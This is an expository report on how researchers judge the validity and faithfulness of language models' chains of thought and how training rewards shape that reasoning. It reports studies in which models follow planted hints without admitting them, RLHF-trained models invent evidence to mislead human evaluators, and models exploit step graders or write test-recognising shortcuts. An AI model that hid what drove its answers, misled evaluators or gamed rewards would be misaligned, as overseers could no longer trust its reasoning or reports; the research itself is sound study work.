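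## Judging a chain of thought, 2023–2026

Writing out the reasoning usually makes a model's answers more logical. It also lets readers ask whether the written steps are valid and whether they faithfully reflect the process that produced the answer.

### One problem, four cases

A jacket costs £100. The shop raises the price by 10%, then cuts the new price by 10%. What does the jacket cost now?

The answer is £99. Suppose a model writes one of the two traces below. It may have worked through the steps it wrote, or it may have copied its answer from a note that somebody had left in the prompt. (The note gives £99 in the first row and £100 in the second.)

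| Trace | The model worked through these steps | The model copied the answer |
|---|---|---|
| "The rise takes the price to £110. Ten per cent of £110 is £11. So the jacket costs £99." | Valid and faithful | Valid but unfaithful |
| "A 10% rise and a 10% cut cancel out. So the jacket costs £100." | Invalid but faithful | Neither valid nor faithful |

Anyone who can work out percentages can tell the rows apart. The second trace is invalid because the cut applies to a higher price than the rise did, so the two don't cancel out. The wording is identical across the columns, so you can only find out which column a trace belongs in by experimenting on the model or looking inside it.

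Traces also differ in how *persuasive* they are, meaning how readily a human reader accepts them. A persuasive trace may be neither valid nor faithful. "A 10% rise and a 10% cut cancel out" sounds right to many people, and the calculation that ends in £99 is just as convincing when the model copied its answer. Believable conclusions misled most of Evans and colleagues' students, even though the arguments had only two premises. A trace with hundreds of steps gives a reader many more chances to miss a mistake. Forty pages of dense algebra, on the other hand, may be valid and faithful but persuade nobody.

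### Planting a hint

Researchers can test whether a model copies an answer by planting a hint in its prompt. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues added cues favouring a particular answer, such as a suggestion from a supposed expert. Models often followed these cues but gave other reasons in their chains of thought. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

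Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, recounts both studies and extends the second to 12 models whose weights are publicly available. The test works like this:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the question again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
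4. Check whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

Among the answers that a hint changes, the faithfulness rate is the share whose traces acknowledge the hint. If a hint changes 200 answers and 120 of those traces acknowledge it, the rate is 60%.

Young collected 10,276 changed answers using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Faithfulness rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not reliably more faithful.

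Young judged the traces in two ways, and the results differ a good deal. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether the trace depended on the hint to reach its answer. In the other, a program searched the trace for phrases such as "the professor believes", and three other models judged any trace that had no match.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and three models |
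|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Young concludes from the first column of figures that models are least open about social pressure, but in the second column they acknowledge the professor's opinion more than any other hint. This is probably because the phrase search counts every mention of the professor, including mentions in traces that then defend the answer on other grounds. So a faithfulness rate means little unless we know what the tester counted as an acknowledgement. For DeepSeek-R1, Young found a rate of 74.8%, nearly double the earlier 39%, and suggests that more explicit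 hints, changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement explain the gap.

A rougher keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of the final answers that users see. Young describes this as suppression. That goes beyond the evidence, because an answer to a multiple-choice question is usually short and leaves out most of the trace. Even so, a user who sees only the answer will rarely learn that a hint decided it.

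### Cutting and corrupting the trace

Another way to test faithfulness is to change the trace and see whether the answer changes too. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this in four ways with a large model that its developers had trained as an assistant:

- Cutting: they stopped the trace after each sentence and asked for an answer straight away. If the answer is already settled after one sentence, the remaining sentences didn't produce it.
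- Corrupting: they put a mistake into one sentence and let the model carry on from there.
- Rewording: they paraphrased the trace, in case the model was hiding information in its choice of words.
- Filling: they replaced the trace with rows of dots, in case the model only needed more time to compute.

In one problem, 30% of the people in an imaginary country own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly multiplied 0.30 by 0.24 and chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the trace, the model calculated 6%. That wasn't one of the options, so it chose 4.67%. It had evidently used the corrupted sentence, although the correct figure was still in the question.

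Having the trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. Dots didn't improve accuracy, and paraphrased traces worked about as well as the originals, so neither extra computing time nor hidden codes seemed to explain why traces helped. On most tasks, larger models depended less on their traces.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) points out that cutting a trace shows whether a model needs it, while corrupting a trace shows whether a wrong one constrains what comes next. A model might be able to price the jacket correctly without writing anything. But if we inserted "The rise takes the price to £120", it might still take 10% from that and answer £108.

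More recent work has qualified the finding about larger models. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, used a puzzle in which four boxes hold the letters A to D and the model writes down their contents after each swap. For example, if the order after the first swap is B, A, C, D, the experimenter might change that line of the trace to C, A, B, D. If the next swap is between boxes 3 and 4, a model that relies on what it has written will continue with C, A, D, B, while the correct order is B, A, D, C. Each step has only one right continuation, so a program can check which line the model followed.

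The smallest model in Alibaba's Qwen3 series carried the altered line through to its answer 16% to 18% of the time. The largest that Xin tested, with 14 billion parameters, did so 97% to 100% of the time. Without written steps, even the models good at the puzzle did no better than guessing once there were four or more swaps. Larger models may therefore depend less on a trace when they can answer without one, and more when they can't. This is encouraging for anyone who reads traces of difficult work, though much larger models can presumably do more swaps without writing them down.

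A model that relies heavily on its trace can also fail to correct errors in it. The list of swaps was still in the prompt, so a careful reasoner could have noticed that the altered line was wrong and corrected it, but no model did this more than 6% of the time.

### When the tests disagree

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests fail to distinguish unfaithful traces from incomplete ones. Every short explanation leaves something out, so a trace that omits the professor might still accurately describe the steps the model took under the professor's influence.

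Researchers gave hints to three small models and found that at least 80% of the traces omitted a hint that had changed the answer. They then replaced these traces with three dots. This changed more than a fifth of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one, so the traces had helped to produce the answers.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many traces for each question and estimated how often at least one in a batch would mention the hint. For one model, a batch of 16 contained a mention nearly 90% of the time when the hint came from a professor. They take this as a sign that the model is compressing its explanation, since it sometimes mentions the professor. But if each trace has only a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. The distinction between omission and falsehood is a good one, but it doesn't much help someone overseeing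 a model, who normally reads one trace, and that trace may omit the cause that decided the answer.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, bring these ideas together. They write P for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer. In faithful reasoning, information passes from P to C and then to A. In unfaithful reasoning, some of it takes a shortcut from P to A. They set three requirements for a faithful trace:

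- *Sufficiency*: the trace settles the answer. In symbols, H(A | C) is low, where H(A | C) is the uncertainty about the answer that remains once you have the trace.
- *Completeness*: once you have the trace, the prompt gives you almost no further information about the answer. In symbols, I(P; A | C) ≈ 0.
- *Necessity*: changing the trace would change the answer.

If a model copies £99 from a note while writing out the correct calculation, its trace is sufficient, because a reader can predict the answer from it, but not necessary, because the model would have answered £99 without it. If the trace instead ended with "so it costs about £100" and the model then gave the note's £99, the trace would be incomplete.

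Necessity is expensive to test directly, so Jia and colleagues estimate it. For each token t in the text, they calculate how sharply the model's probability for its answer would respond to a tiny change in the numbers that represent that token. Call this sensitivity g(t). Their measure of necessity is the trace's share of the total:

necessity ≈ (sum of g(t) over the trace) / (sum of g(t) over the prompt, trace and answer).

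If the sensitivities add up to 2 for the prompt, 7 for the trace and 1 for the answer, the trace's share is 7/10 = 0.7. The prompt's share, here 0.2, is their estimate of how much the model uses the shortcut.

To validate these measures, they compared two models on science questions with hints. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hints that changed its answers 89.4% of the time, compared with 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. Qwen3-8B also scored as more faithful on the sensitivity measures and the sufficiency measure, but as less faithful on another measure of necessity, which compares the model's answers with and without access to the trace. This is weak evidence for the successful measures, since ranking two models at random would be right half the time. The benchmark was also the kind of hint test that Zaman and Srivastava criticise. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*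 (2026) warns more generally that these measures are tied to particular tasks and that training a model to do better on one may not improve its score on another.

A trace could meet all three requirements and still be invalid. If a model really concluded that the rise and the cut cancel out, and answered £100 for that reason, its trace would be sufficient, complete and necessary.

### Which steps matter

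Even when a whole trace influences the answer, most of its steps may not. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of individual steps. They stopped a trace just before a step, let the model finish it 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. Then they did the same from just after the step. The step's importance is the difference:

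importance = P(same final answer, after the step) − P(same final answer, before the step).

In one geometry solution, the model wrote two sentences that raised a possible error. The first was about how it had set up the problem, and it made no difference to the answer. After the second, which was about the coordinates of a point, the probability of the model's final answer rose from about 52% to 94%, an importance of 0.42. The two sentences look much alike, so a reader would have little reason to pick out the second.

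Du and colleagues tested whether language models could pick out such steps by reading. They counted a step as important if it changed the probability by more than ten percentage points, as about 2% of steps did. On solutions with wrong answers, models they trained for the task did reasonably well. Of the 0.5% of steps these models ranked highest, 55% to 60% were important. On solutions with correct answers, only 8% to 16% were. Because the measurements are noisy, even an ideal judge would have scored only about 72% on those solutions, but that is still far better than the trained models did. Readers therefore can't rely on reading the text to find the step that led a model to a correct answer.

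This method also shows how a hint affects a trace. On questions about who was in the wrong in a dispute, 58% of one small model's traces contained at least one important step. When the researchers added a hint, only 15% did, and the model's answer was mostly determined before it began to write.

A step with an importance of zero can still be essential to the argument. Suppose a model writes "The rise takes the price to £110" every time it tries the jacket problem. Adding that sentence to an unfinished trace changes nothing, because the model was going to write it anyway, but the calculation depends on it. Du and colleagues make the same point about evaluating logical expressions. Their measure finds the steps that change the course of a model's work, which may not be the ones that are logically necessary.

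### Checking the steps

Validity depends only on the question and the text, so checking it requires none of these experiments, though someone or something still has to do the checking.

People can mark each step as right or wrong. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) cites PRM800K, a large collection of such labels for solutions to mathematics problems. People have the advantage of understanding what a question means, but they are slow and can accept a wrong step because its conclusion is believable. Small doubts about each step also add up over a long trace.

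Language models are faster, but they tend to rate their own work favorably. In *FACT-E*, Sun, Zuo and colleagues (2026) try to correct for this by having the model compare two continuations of the same trace. They cut the trace in two, have the model write a damaged version of the second part, and ask it which version is better. In one example, the original trace correctly uses the sine of an angle to find a triangle's longest side, and the damaged one uses the same calculation for the wrong side. Both versions come from the same model and start the same way, so the model can't choose between them by favoring its own style. A trace scores well if the model usually prefers the original. However, this shows only that the original is better than the damaged version. A trace that already contains a mistake can still score well because the damaged version contains an additional one.

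Sun and colleagues call this score "intra-chain faithfulness". They define it by the logical connections between steps and the correctness of each step, which makes it a measure of validity as this report uses the word. The name can easily mislead. The correct calculation of £99 ought to get a high score even if the model copied the answer, and someone could then cite that score as evidence that the trace shows how the model reached the answer. A trace that accurately recorded the model's mistake about percentages would get a low score and look as if it concealed something. Sun and colleagues conflate the two ideas themselves when they cite Turpin's and Lanham's studies, which examined what produced the answer, to support a remark about broken logical links. When a paper reports that a method improves faithfulness, it's worth checking what the researchers tested.

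A simpler automatic check tests whether each step contradicts the one before it. In *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026) found that scores from this check had no significant correlation with accuracy across seven models and four sets of questions. The scores might reflect something that accuracy misses, or the check might be a poor measure. Şenol and colleagues cite earlier work in which checks of this kind agreed only moderately with human judgments. The method can't detect a contradiction between the second step and the ninth, and consecutive steps can be consistent without one following from the other. For example, "so the price is back where it started" doesn't follow from "The shop raised the price by 10% and then cut it by 10%", but it doesn't obviously contradict it either.

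Formal tools are the strictest way to judge a chain of thought. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems, for which a program can determine which quantities each step should use. The training problems needed at most 15 operations, and all their traces were valid. Invalid traces accompanied 0.5% of the models' correct answers on new problems with 15 operations, and 31.6% on problems with 23.

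Nearly half of those invalid traces were too garbled for the program to read. Just over half had correct arithmetic and no undefined symbols, and failed only when the program compared them with the problem.

An invalid trace may still help the model. In another experiment, Puduppully and colleagues scrambled the words in the first 30% of each training trace's sentences, and the models learned to write scrambled openings. None of the models' traces was valid, but they still solved 75% of the 15-operation problems, compared with 25% for a model trained to answer without a trace.

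The program also doesn't check whether a step adds or multiplies its quantities, so it can approve a trace that leads to a wrong answer. It can also reject valid reasoning. In one problem, a salt marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as there are manatees in the marsh. A trace that used the number of manatees in place of the number of glands would fail, even though the problem states that the two are equal. Some failed traces may therefore have been valid arguments that took a route the program wasn't written to accept.

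Most traces are in ordinary language, so somebody has to translate them before a formal tool can check them. If the translator turned "cuts the new price by 10%" into "cuts the new price by £10", the tool would correctly verify that the jacket costs £100, but only for the mistranslated argument.

### Which property to measure

Nwadike and colleagues think researchers should measure both validity and faithfulness, but they argue that validity most directly supports claims about reasoning ability. They define reasoning as a search for a connection between the question and the answer, through as many intermediate steps as the problem requires. A correct final answer is weak evidence of such a search, because the model might have remembered the answer or used a shortcut. A faithful trace isn't enough either, because it may show only that the model reasoned badly. They consider valid steps evidence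 that the model can find such a connection.

This argument is convincing for the model that treats percentage changes as cancelling out. An accurate record of that mistake would not make its reasoning good. But one valid trace can't rule out a shortcut, since a model that copied £99 can write out a perfect calculation afterwards. The argument works better for many traces on new problems. If a model keeps producing valid derivations where there is nothing to copy, the natural explanation is that it can construct them. That ability is worth having, whether or not the model used it to choose its answers.

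Someone who reads traces to oversee a model has different needs. A bank might use a model to assess loan applications. The model might refuse one with a trace that validly derives the refusal from the applicant's income and the bank's rules on discretionary loans, even though it would have approved the same application from a different postcode. The trace's validity is harmful in this case because it gives the bank's staff a good reason to stop investigating. Jia and colleagues hold that a trace is useful for monitoring only when it faithfully reflects the computation behind the answer.

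That is probably too strict. Young describes an argument by Bowen Baker and colleagues that traces can be informative for monitoring without mirroring everything inside the model. The bank needs to know about the postcode, but it doesn't need a full account of the computation. Xin adds that monitoring should work best on tasks the model can't do without writing out its steps. A loan decision may not be one of them, and training can also change what a model writes in its trace.

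Puduppully and colleagues suggest that validity matters for oversight too, because a trace has to be valid before anyone can draw stronger conclusions from its meaning. This seems wrong as a general rule. The trace about percentages cancelling out is invalid, but if it is faithful, an overseer can see from it exactly where the model's reasoning goes wrong. Their experiments do support a narrower warning that traces that are reliable on familiar problems may become unreliable on harder ones.

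### Reaching a conclusion and justifying it

Philosophers distinguish between how someone reached a conclusion and what justifies it. A mathematician might guess a theorem and prove it a month later, but only the proof justifies the theorem. For a model's reasoning trace, validity is about whether the steps justify the answer, and faithfulness is about whether they show how the model reached it.

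This removes much of the disagreement. A valid calculation is enough to show that the jacket costs £99, even if the model copied the answer from a note. But the copying matters a great deal when you are deciding whether to trust the model with the next price, because the next note may be wrong.

The two can't always be separated, though. A patient who reads a long trace about drug interactions may be unable to check any of its steps. The patient's best evidence for the answer is then that the model usually gets such questions right, and for the right reasons, so how the model reached its conclusion is part of the patient's reason for believing it.

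The distinction also leaves open what it takes to reason well. Suppose a juror hears conclusive evidence of guilt but votes to convict because of the defendant's tattoos, then recites the evidence when asked to explain the vote. The verdict is justified and the explanation is valid, but the juror reasoned badly because the evidence played no part in the decision. Likewise, valid traces can show that a model can construct good arguments, but to show that it reached its answers by good reasoning, researchers also need evidence that those arguments produced the answers. Boghossian would add that the model must have taken its premises to support its conclusions.

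## Rewards for reasoning, 2022–2026

Developers can use a standard of reasoning to train a model as well as to test it. They have the model attempt a problem several times, give each attempt a reward, and adjust the model so that attempts like the highest-rewarded ones become more likely. The reward might depend on whether people approve of the attempt, whether its answer is right, or whether its steps are valid. A flaw in the standard does more harm in training than in testing, because training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever scores well, including work that scores well only because of the flaw.

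### Rewarding what people approve

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people judge a sample of a model's responses, and a second model learns to predict their judgments because having people judge every response would take far too long. The developer then trains the first model to get high scores from the second. This is the plainest form of the human standard, since the reward goes to whatever people accept when they read it.

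*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) separates the correctness of a response from the rating people give it, and tests whether training on ratings widens the gap between correctness and ratings. This separation matches Frege's distinction between being true and being taken to be true, though the paper doesn't draw on him.

The researchers trained one small model to choose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and to write an argument for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes, with the passage in front of them, to decide which answer was right. The researchers tried two rewards, one learned from general preferences on Chatbot Arena and the other from people's judgments of similar arguments. Another small model wrote programs. Engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to check them and could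 run the code. All the evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts.

| Effect of training | Questions, general reward | Questions, specific reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses that evaluators approved | up 9.4 points | up 6.0 points | up 14.3 points |
| Verdicts that were mistaken | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong responses that evaluators accepted | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | up 18.3 points |

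Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last row covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which problems it failed can't explain the rise.

After training, the model defended wrong answers by selecting evidence that supported them or inventing it. It also gave consistent but untrue arguments, which a reader who checks only for contradictions would accept. Its programs became harder to read and more often passed the few simple tests that the students wrote for them.

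The models were small and are now old, and the evaluators had limited time. The correct answers about the passages also came from people, with three to five answering each question without a time limit. So this part of the experiment compares what people accept quickly with what they accept after careful reading, and careful reading did better. The specific reward also came from people with no time limit, yet it misled the evaluators just as badly. Giving raters more time doesn't help much if the model that imitates them learns only part of what they were looking for.

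### Rewarding the right answer

For a problem with a known answer, a developer can leave the raters out. The simplest outcome reward is

R = 1 if the final answer is correct, and R = 0 if it isn't.

This reward depends on whether the answer is correct, not on whether anyone finds the response persuasive. But it also doesn't depend on how the model reached the answer. Suppose a model solving the jacket problem writes, "The rise takes the price to £109. Ten per cent of £109 is £10. So the jacket costs £99." The two mistakes cancel out, so the model still receives a reward of 1.

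The usual training method reinforces both mistakes. It compares each attempt with the others on the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

If two attempts out of eight are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. A right attempt therefore has an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about 1.7, and a wrong one about −0.6. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, as *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) points out, so "£109" becomes more likely along with "£99". Over many problems, bad steps should become less likely, because mistakes seldom cancel out. But steps that don't harm the answer can survive, even if they are invalid.

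If all eight attempts fail, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards. This happens about two-thirds of the time on a problem that the model solves once in twenty attempts (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66), so outcome rewards are least useful on hard problems.

In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026) used outcome reward to train a seven-billion-parameter model on logic problems that ask whether a statement follows from a list of premises. On the hard problems, the share it answered correctly rose from 46.0% to 91.3%, but the share it answered correctly with valid steps rose only from 9.0% to 22.0%. So after training, about three-quarters of its correct answers on these problems came with invalid reasoning.

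In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) looked instead at whether a model's written reasoning was closely connected to its answer. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, on 40 kinds of task and compared its reasoning traces from before and after training.

One of their measures, *causal importance*, is a finer version of Lanham and colleagues' cutting test, with a cut after every token instead of every sentence. Write p for the probability that the model gives to its eventual answer after the cut, and q for the probability it gives after the full trace. The difference between them is

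H((p + q)/2) − ½[H(p) + H(q)],

which is the calculation from the mussels example with different numbers in it. Causal importance is the average difference over all the cuts. If the model gives its answer a probability of 25% after a cut and 95% after the full trace, the difference is 0.42 bits. If it was already at 90%, the difference is only 0.01, because the rest of the trace changed almost nothing.

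The other measure, *sufficiency*, tests whether an outsider could use the trace. The researchers delete the answer from it and have a stronger model work out the answer twice, once from the trace alone and once from the trace and the question. The trace scores 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't.

Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. By the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, so the model's answers on those tasks were more or less fixed before it wrote anything. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy had improved by more than 50 percentage points.

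Yu and colleagues suspected that the model could do many of these tasks without reasoning in words. They trained it again to answer directly, and accuracy was about as good or better on tasks where the traces had scored poorly on both measures. The trained model's traces tended to contain slopes, equations and a final calculation in geometry problems, but in problems about rearranging a grid of numbers they often shrank to a vague plan while accuracy went up. This fits Xin's finding that larger models followed their traces closely on a puzzle they couldn't solve without writing.

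The decline can be avoided. Both measures improved when the researchers first trained the model on a few good worked examples. They also improved when the researchers added the measures to the reward, and accuracy was as high as with outcome reward alone. Neither measure tests validity, though.

### Rewarding the steps

Researchers had known since at least 2022 that models can reach correct answers through invalid arguments. In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to predict the labels that humans had given to individual reasoning steps in PRM800K, a dataset the team had collected. Choosing the solution this model rated highest gave more correct answers than choosing with a model trained only on final answers. But Chen and colleagues consider human labeling too expensive on a large scale.

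A computer program can mark reasoning steps if they are written in a formal language. Chen and colleagues first had their model write complete proofs for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Only 14% of its attempts on hard problems earned the full reward, and the proofs that passed had little to do with the reasoning the model wrote in English.

They then gave the model an easier job. In their method, PRoSFI, it explains each step in English and adds a short record of the step's conclusion in formal notation, the rule it used, and the earlier lines it relied on. A prover checks whether those lines really imply that conclusion. The reward is:

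| Attempt | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct answer, every step verified | 1.0 |
| Correct answer, some step not verified | 0.3 |
| Wrong answer in the right format | 0.1 |
| Anything else | 0 |

With this reward, the model answered 93.0% of the hard problems correctly, slightly more than with outcome reward. It gave a correct answer with valid steps on 76.1%, compared with 22.0% with outcome reward. Chen and colleagues call this second measure "soundness", though it doesn't measure whether the premises are true. On a set of unfamiliar problems, it fell to 56.1%, compared with 11.9% with outcome reward.

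Another language model judged which reasoning was valid for these figures, because there was too much for people to check. It may have made mistakes, but the gap is too wide for a few errors to explain. It also wasn't used in training, so the trained model hadn't learned to produce reasoning that this judge would mark as valid.

### A puzzle about pets

A step can pass a validity check and still be useless. In *Rewarding Novel Deductions*, Ali, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to reward only the steps that make progress toward a solution. Their method, SPRING, has the model translate a puzzle's clues into formal notation and then alternate between English and formal steps. A solver (a program that determines whether a set of formal claims can all be true together) checks each formal step.

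In a small puzzle of the kind they used, Ann, Bob and Cal own a cat, a dog and a fish, one each. Bob owns the dog, and Ann does not own the cat.

Ali and colleagues separate the rules of a puzzle from its clues. In this one, the rule is that each person has exactly one of the three pets and no two people share one. The clues are the sentences about Bob's dog and Ann's not having the cat. SPRING's definitions are roughly these:

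- A step is *valid* if the rules and clues together imply it. (They must also be consistent with it, which prevents anything from counting as valid just because the clues contradict each other.)
- A step is *tautological* if the rules imply it without any help from the clues.
- A step is *novel* if it is valid, isn't tautological, doesn't restate a clue, and doesn't follow from the rules and the steps accepted so far.
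- A step is *contradictory* if it can't be true together with the rules, the clues and the steps accepted so far.

The test for novelty leaves out the clues because the rules and clues together already imply every valid step, so no step would be novel if the solver used them. Leaving them out lets a step count as progress when the model had to use a clue to reach it.

Suppose a model writes these four steps in order.

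| Step | Do the rules and clues imply it? | Do the rules alone imply it? | Do the rules and earlier steps imply it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann owns the fish. | Yes | No | No | Valid and novel |
| Ann owns one pet. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Valid but tautological |
| Ann owns the fish or Cal owns the dog. | Yes | No | Yes | Valid but not novel |
| Cal owns the dog. | No | No | No | Contradictory |

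Bob has the dog and Ann doesn't have the cat, so Ann must have the fish. That step uses both clues. "Ann owns one pet" is true in every puzzle with this rule. The "or" sentence is true because its first half is true, and that half already appears in the model's output. Cal can't own the dog because Bob does.

"Cal owns the cat" would have been a better fourth step. It is novel even after "Ann owns the fish", because knowing Ann's pet still leaves Cal with either the cat or the dog. The model has to go back to the clue about Bob to decide between them, which solves the puzzle.

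### Paying for clutter

If the reward were one point for each valid step, a model that wrote "Ann owns the fish" and "Cal owns the cat" would get two points for solving the puzzle. It could get a third by adding "Ann owns the fish or Cal owns the dog," a fourth by adding "Ann owns the fish or Bob owns the cat," and so on without limit. The model would be rewarded for the endless clutter that Harman said our beliefs imply, though his objection was about what people ought to believe.

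Rewarding the *proportion* of valid steps wouldn't solve the problem. A trace with two valid steps and one mistake would score 67%. Adding seven trivial valid steps would raise the score to 90% without fixing the mistake.

SPRING's test for novelty rules out these additions but still allows some padding. A model could write "Ann owns the fish or Cal owns the dog" before "Ann owns the fish", and both steps would be novel. Each novel step has to exclude at least one arrangement of the pets that the earlier steps left open. There are six possible arrangements and one is correct, so a trace can contain at most five novel steps, although two are enough. A puzzle with five houses and five kinds of thing to place in them has 120⁵ arrangements, or about 25 billion, so the limit is too high to matter in practice.

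The models don't seem to have exploited this. One of them, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, averaged 22 steps on the puzzles it solved with the reward for novelty and 35 without it. On puzzles it failed, the averages were 9 and 49, and contradictions rose from about 0.5 to 6.8 per hundred steps without the reward. The reduced version still rewarded steps for being consistent with the final answer, as well as penalising contradictions, so this isn't quite a test of rewarding validity alone. But the results show that penalising errors wasn't enough to keep the reasoning on track.

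The full reward is a weighted sum. If the solver can use the translated clues, it is

R = B + (0.5 + 0.5 × accuracy) × P,

where B = 0.15 × readable by the solver + 0.10 × format + 0.60 × accuracy, and P = 0.40 × novelty + 0.30 × consistency with the final answer − 0.15 × contradiction. Suppose every term can be at most 1. A correct answer with the best possible steps then earns 0.85 + 0.70 = 1.55. A correct answer with steps that earn nothing gets 0.85, and a wrong answer with the best possible steps gets 0.25 + 0.35 = 0.60. So even a method designed to reward reasoning puts a correct answer with worthless steps above a wrong answer with excellent ones. PRoSFI also gives more for a correct answer with a bad step than for any wrong answer. Both methods mix two standards, and the answer has the larger share.

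Ali and colleagues compared SPRING with the better of two outcome rewards on larger puzzles about houses, questions from the American law school admission test, and puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved, first with the outcome reward and then with SPRING.

| Model | Houses | Law school test | Liars and truth-tellers |
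|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39 → 54 | 36 → 47 | 74 → 85 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 67 → 74 | 67 → 72 | 77 → 89 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 49 → 56 | 29 → 34 | 81 → 89 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71 → 78 | 67 → 74 | 77 → 93 |

The gains are consistent, and novelty accounts for much of them. Without it, three of the four models did worse on the houses than with outcome reward, and the smallest model solved only 19%. Checking steps with a solver can therefore be worse than not checking them if the reward doesn't favour useful steps.

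### What a formal checker can't see

SPRING's solver works from a translation produced by the model being trained, so errors in the translation can make the formal check unreliable. Ali and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

Suppose the model translates "Ann does not own the cat" as "Ann owns the cat". The translated puzzle still has exactly one solution, in which Cal owns the fish. The solver would accept "Cal owns the fish" as valid and novel. The final answer would be wrong, so the model would lose the reward for accuracy, but it would keep half the reward for its steps.

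A different mistake would go unpenalized. If the model translated the same clue as "Cal owns the cat", the puzzle would have the same solution as before. The solver would accept "Ann owns the fish", and the final answer would be right. But the model would have put part of the answer into the premises, where no step has to justify it. Only comparing the translation with the English would reveal the mistake, because the answer and the steps would both pass their checks.

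Ali and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B-Thinking failed 184 of the 700 test puzzles about houses, and that the solver had found no inconsistency in 84 of these failures. Mistranslation isn't the only possible cause. In one case the reasoning passed the solver's check, but the table of answers put lilies in two houses.

Premises cause less trouble in PRoSFI because its problems come with reliable formal versions. But the prover checks only the formal record of each step. The English beside it may include a claim that the record leaves out, and Chen and colleagues warn that a fully verified record doesn't guarantee that the whole argument is valid.

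Many arguments have no useful formal version. A tenant might ask whether ten days was reasonable notice of a rent increase. A solver can confirm that the increase is lawful if ten days is reasonable notice and reasonable notice makes the increase lawful. But it has to assume that ten days is reasonable, which is what the tenant asked. Rewards from formal checkers are therefore likely to improve reasoning most on puzzles, mathematics and computer code, where a formal version is possible.

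### Learning to grade ordinary proofs

Most mathematical proofs are written in ordinary language with some symbols, and they often have no separate final answer for an outcome reward to check. One solution is to train a language model to grade the proofs, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did for DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025. DeepSeek trained one model to find faults in proofs and grade them, and used the grades to reward another model for writing better proofs. The grader could learn to give the right grade but invent faults to justify it, so DeepSeek also had a model check whether the faults were real.

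This avoids translation, but it brings back a problem from human ratings. A trained grader rewards whatever it classifies as valid, even when it is wrong, and the model that writes the proofs may learn to exploit those errors. Agrawal and colleagues saw this happen with graders that score the individual steps of mathematics solutions. When they trained models to maximise the combined step scores, the scores went up while the number of correct answers stayed flat. Frege's distinction applies to these graders as well as to people.

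Their graders were also least reliable on harder problems, where developers would need them most. On a fairly standard set of problems, high scores mostly went to correct solutions, but on harder sets, many correct solutions got low scores. Multiplying the step scores can add to the problem by penalizing longer solutions. A solution with twenty steps that each score 0.95 gets 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, while one with five such steps gets 0.77, so a model could raise its score by explaining less.

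As a remedy, Agrawal and colleagues use the grader only when every attempt at a problem fails, because the model then can't learn from outcome reward. If any attempt succeeds, the reward depends only on whether each answer is correct. When the grader is used, its scores count only relative to those of other attempts at the same problem, so a trick that raises them all equally gives no advantage. This improved accuracy and reduced the exploitation. But the method needs problems whose answers a program can check, so it doesn't help with the proofs that made a grader necessary.

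### A penalty on written reasoning

All these methods try to improve written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that went wrong when a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally also applied to what the model wrote while thinking. A shortcut is a way of getting the reward without properly doing the task, such as writing a program that recognises the tests and prints the expected results.

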